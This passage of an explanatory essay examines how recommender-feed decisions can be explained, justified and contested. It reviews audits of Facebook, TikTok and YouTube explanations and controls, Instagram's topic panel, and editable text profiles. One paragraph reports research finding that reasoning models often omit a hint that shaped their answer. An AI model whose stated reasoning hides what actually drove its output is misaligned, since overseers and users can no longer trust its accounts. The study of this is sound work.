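Clément Henin, then a doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, and his supervisor Daniel Le Métayer based a method of contesting decisions on the distinction between explanations and justifications. They discuss the distinction directly in *Beyond Explainability* and *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*. In Tajouri and colleagues' summary of their position, an explanation conveys knowledge about the system without relying on anything outside it, whereas a justification claims that the outcome is good by an outside standard, such as a legal or ethical norm. Anyone defending a decision must therefore state the norm and show that the decision satisfies it.

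Henin and Le Métayer's framework, Algocate, turns this into an exchange in which the person affected can question the decision and the system replies. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a refused loan. The lender says that the applicant's debts exceed 45 per cent of her income and that its credit policy, based on national consumer credit rules, forbids loans above that level. She objects that she has just found a permanent job. The lender replies that the rule exists to keep people from taking on too much debt and that it must treat all applicants alike. In another of their examples, an applicant with past defaults explains that they came from a short illness and that she has paid on time since. The lender concedes that its rule, a generalisation from expert opinion, may not hold for her, and agrees to review the case.

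The viewer could challenge the reply weight in the same way. Suppose the operator says it wants to encourage conversation and that replies are a sign of it. She could accept this norm but argue that the clip doesn't meet it, since the reply the system predicts she will write is an insult to a stranger. The operator would then need evidence, such as how often replies to similar clips lead to further exchange and how many are abusive. Depending on what it found, it might keep the weight, count hostile replies for less, or admit that it chose 10 to keep people on the service longer. She could also reject the norm and argue that conversation shouldn't outrank learning some history, a dispute that evidence about replies can't settle.

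Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer that a justification has to refer to an external norm, and they think its aim is to win the reasoned agreement of the person who receives it. Someone might accept a decision because it reflects values she shares, even if no rule demanded it. France's university admissions platform, Parcoursup, shows why they care about the recipient. Its designers defend it as lawful. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute this, but they believe that a good student deserves a place on the course she chose, and an argument about legality doesn't address that belief. An operator would make the same mistake if it answered a viewer's objection to her feed by telling her that the feed complied with all applicable rules.

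Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that a justification aimed at agreement may offer reasons the recipient will like instead of the real ones. In their example, a company rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it hires nearby to support the local economy, when it really wants to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. Even an honest justification may cite a norm that played no part in the design. The operator's praise of conversation, for example, could be sincere even if the operator thought of that reason years after choosing the weight.

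The best protection is to check the justification against a faithful explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, recommend that an institution publish the norms it claims to follow and a descriptive record of what it did, so that people can hold it responsible when the two don't match. If the operator says it values conversation but its records show that it set the weight by measuring time spent on the app, the viewer needs both documents to see the discrepancy. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) goes further and treats the explanation as part of the justification, as is common in law.

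### "Justification" as sales copy

In research on recommender systems, "justification" often has another meaning, a readable text about why a person might like an item, such as "a gripping thriller for fans of courtroom drama". Wang and colleagues use it in roughly this way when they say that language models can generate "human-readable natural language justifications". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes yet another definition, in which justification answers the question of why we should believe that a prediction is correct. Kolářová and Schmude expressly distinguish their own use from generated text that rationalises a single output.

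A text about the gripping thriller may help someone decide whether to watch it, but it doesn't defend the rule that put the film first or the operator's reasons for it. A system could produce excellent justifications of this kind for every item in the angry viewer's feed without answering her question about replies.

### What tests have found

In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed 78 MovieLens users film recommendations with 21 different explanations and asked how likely they would be to see each film. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best. A statement that MovieLens had predicted well for the user in the past came close behind, although it contains no information about the film. Some explanations did worse than none. The study showed that the form of an explanation affects how people receive a recommendation, but it mainly measured persuasion, so a false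 explanation could have scored as well as a true one.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires some knowledge of the real cause. Advertisers have some of this knowledge because they choose conditions that people must meet to see an advertisement. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) ran their own controlled advertising campaigns on Facebook and compared the conditions they had set with the text people saw after pressing "Why am I seeing this?". According to Privacy International's summary, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

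Facebook's explanations showed at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen, and tended to pick the most common. An advertiser targeting people with a rare and sensitive interest could add a second condition that nearly everyone met, and Facebook would show only that one. The explanations also said that there might be other reasons, but Quartz reported that this part could be wrong too, since it mentioned location even when the researchers had not specified one. Facebook responded that it reviews ads before publication and tries to catch advertisers who disguise their targeting. Such a review might stop some abuse, but it would not make the explanations more complete.

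Even a full list of the advertiser's conditions would have only partly explained why a user saw the advertisement. Many people meet the conditions, and Facebook's system decides which of them see it.

Ordinary videos are harder to test, because no outsider sets the conditions. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou got round this in their audit of TikTok, *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), by using automated accounts whose every action they controlled. Some accounts did nothing, while others liked videos, shared them or followed their creators. The researchers could not see TikTok's true reasons, but they could spot a reason that referred to something an account had never done. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the explanations they collected were very generic, such as that a video was popular in the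 user's country. Others cited an account's comments on similar videos when that account had not commented on anything.

The second kind is plainly false as a statement about the user, but the first is harder to judge. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which used both automated accounts and data donated by real users, found that TikTok chose only about 30 to 50 per cent of videos on the basis of a user's interests and earlier actions. For many of the rest, popularity in her country may really have been a reason, but that reason is little use to her because it applies equally to thousands of videos she didn't see. The paper proposes that its statistical model of a feed could supply users with detailed explanations. Since these would be reconstructed from outside TikTok, someone would have to test whether they, too, reflect how the system actually chose the videos.

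The audit's findings may also be out of date. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier tests of what shapes TikTok's feed and got different results. Following an account had the most effect in the older study, but watch time had the most in theirs. They also requested the data TikTok held about their test accounts and found that the system may not have used likes and follows in some tests. If so, an explanation that begins "because you followed" would be false even if the user had followed someone. They did not repeat the test of the explanations, which TikTok may have changed since.

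For explanations written by language models, the best evidence comes from outside recommender systems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer in the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old. They also wrote their reasoning before answering, whereas a model that explains another system's ranking afterwards has even less access to the cause, unless the operator supplies it.

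The same design would work for a feed. If the explanation for a recommended lecture is that the viewer watched two others, the operator can delete those two from her history, rerun the ranking and see whether the lecture drops. The test requires access to the ranking system, so outsiders can't run it properly on a commercial service. As a rough substitute, auditors could set up many pairs of accounts that differ only in those two viewings.

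### Trust without power

Critics object that explanations raise people's trust without giving them any power. Herlocker found that a well-chosen chart made people more willing to accept a recommendation, which supports the claim about trust. Justifications may have the same effect. Kolářová and Schmude argue that justifications make unfavourable decisions easier to accept for people who share the institution's aims, and they present this as an advantage. It could be a disadvantage for a viewer with good grounds for complaint, because an eloquent paragraph about conversation might persuade her to put up with the clips without any change to her feed.

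A right to ask for reasons can achieve little when many people use it, as Parcoursup shows. According to Tajouri and colleagues, a single university department may receive 500 to 1,000 appeals a year, and professors lack the time to answer them properly, so applicants get standardised replies. A feed makes far more choices than an admissions office, so a platform could not write personal replies about individual videos, and automatic replies would tend to be generic, like those that TikTok's accounts received.

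Supporters of explanation reply that people can't challenge what they don't understand. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people harmed by a system cannot meaningfully contest its decisions without some understanding of its features and operation, and that the operator then loses the "fire alarms" that would alert it to faults. This is too strong as a general claim about feeds, since a button can work for a viewer who doesn't know why she saw a clip. But she can't dispute an interest wrongly listed in her profile unless she learns that it is there, and she would hardly think to dispute how much weight the ranking gives to replies if she didn't know it counted them.

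Muralidharan and Savulescu accept contestability as a goal but doubt that openness about how an algorithm works is the way to achieve it. They think it helps people more to understand why a decision is correct. This fits the viewer's complaint about the weight, which a complete printout of the ranking model would not address. It fits the problem of her nephew's viewing history less well, because there she needs to know what the system recorded, and a defence of the recommendation would only distract from that.

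Giving a reason also commits the operator to applying it in other cases. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that a reason is usually a rule or principle broader than the decision it supports. If the operator defends the clip by saying it promotes conversation, the same principle ought to apply to her friend's post and to everyone else's feed. She and others can look for cases where it doesn't. Without a stated reason, any order of items is consistent with whatever the operator later says it intended.

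That commitment has little force if breaking it has no consequences. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as a relationship in which one party owes another a justification and may face a sanction if the other finds it inadequate. By this definition, adding a "why am I seeing this?" link does not by itself make an operator accountable to its users. European law creates some duties to explain, but Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act defines an explanation, and they find no explicit duty to justify in either.

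People who might be subject to an algorithm's decisions seem to want help from other people as well as information. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them to imagine that an algorithm planned by the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Participants wanted information that would help them act, conversations with the officials in charge, and support from outside advisers and others in the same position. An accusation of illegal letting is much more serious than an unwelcome clip, so the study doesn't show how much effort viewers would put into a dispute. Yurrita and colleagues also warn that explanations limited to individual outputs may keep people from questioning a system's goals or data sources, a concern that applies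 to feeds too.

A public answer about the reply weight would be more practical than a personal one, because the same weight can affect millions of people. *Transparency as design publicity* proposes that those responsible for an algorithm declare the design choices they consider relevant, so that the public can debate and revise them. The declaration doesn't have to persuade everyone. An operator could state once how much weight it gives a reply relative to a like and what it hopes to achieve by this, instead of justifying every clip separately, though most operators keep such weights secret. Kolářová and Schmude add that institutions should be mainly responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate. They cite cookie notices as a warning, because these made individuals responsible for their own privacy and many stopped paying attention.

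## Buttons and settings, and whether they work

If the operator's answer about the angry clips doesn't satisfy the viewer, she can try to get rid of them herself. YouTube gives her a dislike button, a menu with "not interested" and "don't recommend channel", and a watch history from which she can remove videos. Other services offer topic lists, word filters, sliders, or a way to reset recommendations. These controls affect the ranking in different ways, so some change it far more with a single press than others.

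### What each control tells the system

"Don't recommend channel" should work as a filter, like muting an account on X. The viewer only has to press it once, and nothing they watch later can outweigh it. But it applies to only one channel, and videos from other channels can replace the ones it removes.

On X, "not interested" affects the ranking score instead, because the predicted chance that a viewer will reject an item is one of the predictions with a negative weight. Suppose the operator in the earlier example does the same, with a weight of −10. After a few presses, the predicted chance that the viewer will reject an angry clip rises from almost nothing to 1.5 per cent. This lowers the clip's score by 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75, which puts it behind her friend's post (0.80) but still ahead of the lecture (0.70). If she then watches a few clips to the end, and the predicted chance of a full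 viewing rises from 0.45 to 0.60, the clip returns to 0.90 and first place.

A dislike is harder to interpret. On YouTube, a viewer has to open a video to dislike it, because the button is on the page where the video plays, and opening it may count as interest. She may also mean that the argument was poor, rather than that she wants fewer videos on the subject. Likes are ambiguous too. In an account of the engineering behind Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta mentions users who like a post and then ask to see less. Facebook later renamed these buttons, which let people say directly what they want, to "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

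Deleting a video from the watch history removes evidence of the viewer's interests, whereas the buttons add evidence against a video. Deletion suits the clips that the viewer's nephew watched, because those should never have counted as hers. Resetting the feed removes all the evidence at once, including the history lectures she wants to keep seeing.

All of these are responses to something the system has already recommended. A slider or a list of topics lets a user say in advance what she wants. GroupLens let MovieLens users adjust how popular and recent their recommended films should be, and the users rated the adjusted lists much more highly than the original ones. They also chose quite different settings from one another, so no single default would have suited them all.

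### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

The most prominent topic list is Instagram's "Your Algorithm", announced in December 2025 in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). It began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the United States. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, and is now available worldwide in English. A user opens a panel and sees an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram has inferred she cares about. She can ask for more or less of each, or type in new ones, and her changes apply to all three parts of the app.

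On Instagram, posts that appear because of an interest the user has chosen carry a label such as "From Running", which she can press to change the setting. The label gives her some feedback by showing which posts her choices have brought in, but it can't show what the system has left out because she asked for less of something. Instagram's announcement also gives no figures for how much the feed changes when she adjusts a topic.

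Facebook has a version too. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that when a user adds an interest, the system temporarily gives that topic extra weight. This avoids the delay that makes many controls hard to judge. It probably also means that the topic will fade if she doesn't watch what it brings, so her behaviour would eventually override her stated interest. Facebook users can also describe what they want to a chatbot.

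The viewer, who opens Instagram for history lectures and friends' posts, can add history as a topic in the app's panel. But she can't ask for more posts from accounts she follows, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* when the feature reached the main feed. Later that month, Instagram described further experiments, including a way to open the panel by dragging down the home screen. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, these experiments failed to address some of users' biggest requests.

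She has another way to see her friends' posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a separate "Following" view, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, and a list of favourite accounts whose posts get priority in the main feed. She can leave the recommended feed or name her favourite friends, but she can't ask for a mix with, for example, twice as many friends' posts. A list of topics is also a poor fit for her complaint about the clips, because she objects to their anger more than to their subject. Asking for less politics might also remove some of the lectures.

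### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla study by Ricks and McCrosky, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random. The volunteers' data included more than 560 million recommended videos, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*. A later recommendation counted as unwanted if it resembled a video that the volunteer had rejected. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* gives the example of someone who rejects an anti-vaccination video. The control has worked if YouTube recommends a cat video next, but not if it recommends more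 anti-vaccination videos.

The "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations compared with people who used none of the controls, and removing a video from the history prevented 29 per cent. Engadget reported that the dislike button prevented only 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent. Mozilla called the effect "meager".

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion by atheists, the political left and the political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations to between 20 and 37 per cent. The account then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single action 40 times. For example, an account assigned to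 "not interested" pressed that button on the first homepage video from the topic, then reloaded the page. If no such video appeared, it only reloaded. Five accounts tried each method on each topic, and 139 of the 140 completed their runs.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage, automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
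| Delete from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

Watching neutral news instead of pressing any buttons cut the topic's share by 38 per cent. The share rose by 32 per cent for accounts that only reloaded the page. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, which seem to depend mainly on that video.

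The two tests took place at about the same time, so a change at YouTube is unlikely to explain the disagreement over "not interested". Repetition probably explains much of it. "Don't recommend channel" needs only one press per channel, and the two tests nearly agree about it. They disagree most about "not interested", whose effect could build up over many presses. If each press removed 5 per cent of whatever remained of a topic, two presses would remove about 10 per cent and forty would remove 87 per cent, close to the two published figures. Neither study measured the effect of each press, so this only illustrates how both results could be true of the same button.

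History deletions differ in a similar way. Forty deletions removed nearly everything the automated account had watched, effectively resetting it, whereas a volunteer who deleted one video usually had years of viewing history left.

The volunteers also kept watching YouTube. Someone who rejected a clip on Monday might watch a similar one on Tuesday, giving the system conflicting evidence. The automated accounts watched nothing while they pressed "not interested", so their viewing didn't contradict the button. Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's volunteers may have pressed YouTube's own buttons in addition to the one the extension had assigned, which would blur the comparison.

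The studies also defined unwanted recommendations differently. The automated test counted every recommendation from a channel that two researchers had assigned to the topic. Mozilla counted recommendations that resembled a video the volunteer had rejected, for whatever reason. A person who rejects a cookery video because she has already seen it may welcome another, but Mozilla would count that second video as a failure of the button. Its measure probably made the controls look somewhat weaker than they were.

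Liu and colleagues compared each account with its own earlier homepage, while Mozilla compared people who used a control with people who didn't. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the automated test also included accounts that did nothing, which makes Mozilla's kind of comparison possible. At the end of the test, the topic took up an average of 34 per cent of the homepage for accounts that did nothing and 3.5 per cent for accounts that had pressed "not interested", or about 90 per cent less.

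Tubefilter (2022) points out that Mozilla's volunteers chose to install the extension and may not be typical, and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's browser. In the automated test, each average for a method and topic rests on only five homepages with ten recommendations each, so a fall from 32 to 24 per cent means four videos. The test's 88 per cent figure best describes what the button could do for someone who pressed it at every opportunity and watched nothing on the topic. Mozilla's figure is a better forecast for a viewer who presses it now and then.

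### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that Mozilla had tested the buttons for something they aren't meant to do. Its spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said viewers can block a video or a channel, but the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers, according to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company also said the report did not account for how YouTube's systems work.

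The reply is a partly valid objection to Mozilla's measure. If "not interested" means only "not this video", seeing more videos of the same kind doesn't show that the button failed. But then a viewer who wants fewer videos of that kind has no button for it, and the words "not interested" don't make that clear.

Liu and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with YouTube's description. Pressing "not interested" cleared most of a topic from their accounts, including videos from channels the accounts had never rejected. "Don't recommend channel" behaved more as YouTube described. After 40 rounds, the blocked channels supplied at most 2 per cent of the homepage, but other channels on the same topic supplied 16 to 24 per cent. Some of Mozilla's participants had less success with this control. One told the researchers that blocked sources "eventually return", in a passage quoted on Slashdot.

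Mozilla gave too little weight to the worry, shared by Liu and colleagues, that people could use effective controls to create echo chambers, shutting out every view but their own. But the viewer wants fewer insults and more lectures, and ranking by engagement did little to protect her from a narrow range of content when it filled her evenings with angry clips.

### TikTok's mobile feed

YouTube may have changed its controls since both tests were done. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok on its mobile app, which accounts for about two thirds of its traffic. Most earlier audits had used the website. Their main innovation was a way to copy an account: they recorded the messages its app sent to TikTok about what the account had watched, then sent the same messages from new accounts. In a trial with cooking videos, the copies were shown about as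 many of them as the original. Researchers can then make accounts with identical histories behave differently and see what causes a change in the feed, which is hard for a viewer to tell from her own account.

Each run had three stages of 200 videos. First, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Next, two copies of this account skipped everything, and two others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Finally, one of each pair continued as before while the other went back to watching videos on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues did five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. They used a language model to identify videos on the topic from descriptions and hashtags. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters, though it missed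 about a fifth of cooking videos.

The feed adapted quickly. By the end of the first stage, accounts that showed interest in cooking or betting had got 89 videos on their topic out of 200, and those that showed interest in fitness had got 76. Accounts that showed no interest got 17 cooking videos and three each about fitness and betting. The accounts with no interest are also a rough guide to what resetting the feed would do. It would remove most of an unwanted topic, but the topic could return within a few hundred videos if the user started watching it again.

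Kaplan and colleagues measured how well rejection works in a separate trial with cooking videos:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button's effect outweighed that of watching. The button beat skipping in ten of the fifteen full runs and did about as well in the other five.

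The third stage tested whether the effect lasted. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had gone back to watching videos on the topic got significantly more of them than its twin account, which was still rejecting them.

| Topic (five runs each) | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

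A relapse in this sense is sometimes what the user wants, as when someone takes up cooking again. But if a person trying to stop betting gives in and watches betting videos one evening, the earlier instruction should still hold, and viewing alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The figures for the button may also be lower simply because it left the accounts with fewer videos on the topic to watch when they went back.

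Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users will see effects of this size. The accounts in their audit pursued one topic, never liked or shared anything, and rejected videos more consistently than people do. Like the automated test of YouTube, the audit shows that a determined user can get results. Many TikTok users say that "Not Interested" does nothing, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that these users may be right to be disappointed, because a statistically significant change can be much smaller than the user expected.

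### Feeling in control

Users can also make the opposite mistake and think a control works when it does nothing. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people an experimental social media feed with settings, some of which worked while others had random effects. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that the settings acted as placebos. They also found that using the existing controls on real social media had little effect on satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

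This makes user satisfaction a poor test of whether a control works, because an operator could raise it by adding a setting that has no effect on recommendations. MovieLens users may also have rated their adjusted lists higher partly because they enjoyed adjusting them. Satisfaction matters in itself, but only comparing recommendations, as the YouTube and TikTok tests did, can establish that a control works.

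YouTube users were less satisfied with their controls. More than a third of the 2,757 participants in Mozilla's survey distrusted them, and some had resorted to watching videos while logged out. The difference may be that the effects of the settings in the experiment were hard to check, whereas someone who rejects an anti-vaccination video on YouTube and gets another the next day can see that the control didn't work.

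Users' belief in a button may depend on how visible its result is. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube, and those who had tried the buttons against unwanted videos rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" got 4.10, deletion from the history 3.76, "not interested" 3.42 and dislike 2.52. In the researchers' own automated test, "not interested" worked much better than "don't recommend channel", but in Mozilla's test of real use, "don't recommend channel" worked better, as in the survey ratings. A user who blocks a channel can see that it has gone, but the effect of "not interested" is harder to see because the mix of recommendations was changing anyway.

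Harambam and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, asked 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups what they would want from such controls. The participants tried a prototype news recommender that let them control the information going into the system, the way it chose articles, and the resulting list. Some doubted that the controls gave them any real power. Participants most valued a profile they could understand, with their reading history and adjustable preferences, and some influence over the algorithm, especially when they could use these for their own goals. Because the study only had 21 people try a prototype, it can't show how many users would still adjust the controls after six months.

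### Whether users want the work

Cunningham and colleagues (2025), drawing on a workshop with experts from industry and academia, found that controls over ranking often have low usage rates. Operators can argue from this that people don't want to manage their own feeds. A feed is attractive largely because it takes no effort to use, and TikTok's own documentation, as Kaplan and colleagues quote it, advises people to "simply use and enjoy the app". On this view, a page of settings gives users extra work and gives the operator a way to answer their complaints.

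But low use is weak evidence of what people want if they don't know a control exists. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 94 per cent knew of YouTube's dislike button, which did poorly in both tests. About 44 per cent did not know of "not interested", and nearly two thirds did not know of "don't recommend channel". Among people who knew these last two buttons and had received unwanted recommendations, more than 80 per cent had used them in response. That figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so daily use could still be low. On TikTok, "Not Interested" is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video, and neither is obvious.

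Where a button sits strongly affects whether people use it. Mozilla showed some volunteers a clear button on the recommended video itself instead of leaving the option in a menu, and Liu and colleagues report that these volunteers were more than twice as likely to use it. When an operator hides a control and then cites low usage, that low usage is partly a result of its own design. Some laws now restrict such designs.

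People may also have tried a control and given up. Pressing "not interested" prevented one unwanted recommendation in nine for Mozilla's volunteers, so a user could reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Cunningham and colleagues found that when people do use controls, their choices agree well with measures of quality and with their survey answers about individual items. The few presses an operator gets are therefore informative, and the operator could give each one more weight, as Mozilla recommended to YouTube.

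Rejecting a single topic can take little effort. In the TikTok trial with cooking videos, an account that rejected every cooking video it was shown got only about ten among 200 videos. But people have more than one unwanted topic and use more than one app, and the trial suggests that they will have to repeat some of the work after a lapse. The burden is greatest for those with the most at stake. Someone trying to give up betting, for example, has to look at betting videos to reject them. Liu and colleagues say that these buttons can't replace moderation by the platform, because the harm may happen before the user presses one.

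The objection is therefore right that many people will never manage their feeds, however good the buttons are, and that the operator's defaults will decide what they see. But that doesn't justify withholding effective controls from the people who would use them. How many would is still uncertain, because most tests have measured what a control does, not whether people keep using it once they can find it and it works. Researchers at Princeton have begun to study a more demanding case, in which people use a tool to build a social media feed from scratch (Schwarz, 2026, *What happens when social media users take back control?*).

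## Steering in plain language and correcting the profile

No button on YouTube or topic list on Instagram lets a viewer say that the shouting in her feed bothers her more than the politics. She could easily say this in a sentence, and language models have made it practical for a recommender system to act on what she writes. Researchers have tried two designs. One makes the user profile a short text that she can read and correct. The other leaves the profile unchanged and raises the scores of items that fit a request she has typed.

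### Profiles that people can read

Researchers wanted readable profiles before language models existed. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagined a reader whose electronic newspaper picks stories to suit her. If it keeps offering her Flipper films, she should be able to look up the stored interest and the evidence for it. She might have given high ratings to several children's films about animals, or ordered some from an online service that shares its records. Kay's own software kept the source of each piece of evidence so that it could show this. Such a profile would help with the nephew's clips, because the viewer could trace the mistaken interest to a few evenings on her tablet.

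Researchers at Kay's university, Sydney, also found that such a facility is hard to use. They built a teaching system that adapted its pages to each student's answers to a few questions and explained the changes on request. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for a trial of an early version. Of these, 29 per cent explored how it adapted to them, and about a quarter of that group, roughly nine students, checked what it had added or left out. When five people tried a later version, three needed help to find the explanations, and one never worked out how to change the profile, which held only eight answers.

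Most profiles today are long lists of numbers, which would have been no use to Jane. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a paragraph short and clear enough for a person to review and edit. In their invented example, a user likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Kill Bill* but not *The Hangover*. The system writes that she likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, and it recommends *Felon* and *The Waterboy*. She corrects the profile to say that she dislikes films about drunken behaviour but enjoys more refined romantic comedies, and that she accepts violence if the cinematography is great. The system then suggests *Roman Holiday* and *No Country for Old Men*.

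Radlinski and colleagues wanted the system to recommend from this paragraph alone. The profile then accurately shows what information the system has about a user, and once she deletes an interest, the system has no other record of it to use. But a paragraph holds less information than a long viewing history, and fewer people would read a longer text.

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a recommender works from a text summary instead of ratings. They had GPT-4-turbo summarise up to 50 of a user's ratings in about 200 words, and trained a model to recommend films from the summary. On MovieLens data, the model's recall (roughly the share of a user's later favourites that reach the top 20) was about 0.27, compared with 0.29 to 0.30 for standard models working from the ratings. A version that replaced the summary with a tally of genres got 0.28,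 so the summary added little beyond a count of genres.

Their remedy was to combine the text with the history:

z = α · z_text + (1 − α) · z_history

Each z is a list of numbers that represents the user, and α sets how much the text summary counts relative to her ratings, from 0 (ratings only) to 1 (summary only). With a mixture of the two, recall rose to between 0.31 and 0.32, slightly better than with ratings alone.

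Mixing the text with the history makes corrections less complete. Suppose the viewer's interest in angry clips is 0.8 in both the text and the history, and she deletes the sentence about them. At α = 0.5, the system still uses an interest of 0.4 from her history, although the profile on her screen no longer mentions the clips. Real profiles have no single number for this, but the principle is the same. To remove the interest completely, she would also have to delete the clips from her history, as YouTube already allows.

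Penaloza and colleagues used a language model to make test edits to the profile text. When it swapped a user's favourite and least favourite genres, the recommendations shifted in the expected direction, and shifted further when the text was given more weight. In a smaller edit, the model replaced one sentence with a mention of the themes of a film ranked between 100th and 500th. At α = 1, this typically raised the film by tens of places. Changing a few words had a clear effect, but a film that climbs from 300th to 260th is still ranked far too low for the user to see it.

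A later system builds the text from the items themselves. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, had models describe film trailers, songs and photographs of clothes without seeing their titles, then summarised each user's history from those descriptions. Editing the summary changed the recommendations more than it did in TEARS. On a standard measure of accuracy, recommending from the text scored 3 to 6 per cent lower than seven conventional models for films, 3 to 18 per cent lower for clothes and 9 to 32 per cent lower for songs. Öncel and colleagues call this loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for films. The loss is larger for songs, perhaps because musical taste is harder to put into words.

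Unlike the previous two studies, *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) had real users edit their own profiles. The participants were 20 computer scientists who wanted research papers to read, and each profile was a list of topics inferred from a set of papers. Participants judged about three quarters of the topics correct, deleted five on average and added one. Selecting or rejecting topics then raised the score for the ordering of their top 20 recommendations from 72 to 86, where 100 is a perfect ordering.

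The same people also used a system without a profile, in which they could only remove papers from the set behind the recommendations. That list's score rose from 69 to 82, a gain not significantly different from the one with the profile. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest advantage. It still suggests that deleting items from a history, which requires no new technology, can provide much of the benefit of an editable profile, at least when the history contains only about 25 papers, since few people would want to review ten years of YouTube history this way.

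### Adding a request to the ranking score

An editable profile suits lasting interests. It suits a passing wish less well, since the viewer would have to rewrite it before an evening with her nephew and change it back afterwards. CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues published in October 2025, lets her type a request and adds one term to the ranking score:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

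The base score is the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions. The match, v, estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given the request r, and w is the request weight.

A language model could estimate how well an item matches a request by reading the request and a description of the item. With billions of items, it would have to do this billions of times for every request, so Carroll and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate it. They first had one language model write requests that MovieLens users might make, in ten categories including passing moods, lasting preferences and hopes of personal growth. A second language model judged how well randomly chosen films fitted these requests, producing 220,000 examples.

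They then trained a pair of embedding models on the examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. One model embeds the request and the other embeds the film's description. Training adjusts both models until the inner product of the two embeddings is close to the language model's judgement. The system can compute the film embeddings in advance, so when a request arrives, it only has to embed the request and find the films that match it best. This is fast enough for the retrieval stage, so a request can bring in items that would not otherwise have been among the 500 candidates.

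Suppose the viewer asks for history lectures, and the match is 0 for the angry clip (A), 1 for the lecture (B) and 0.1 for her friend's post (C), which mentions a museum.

| Item | Base score | Match | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry clip | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, history lecture | 0.70 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
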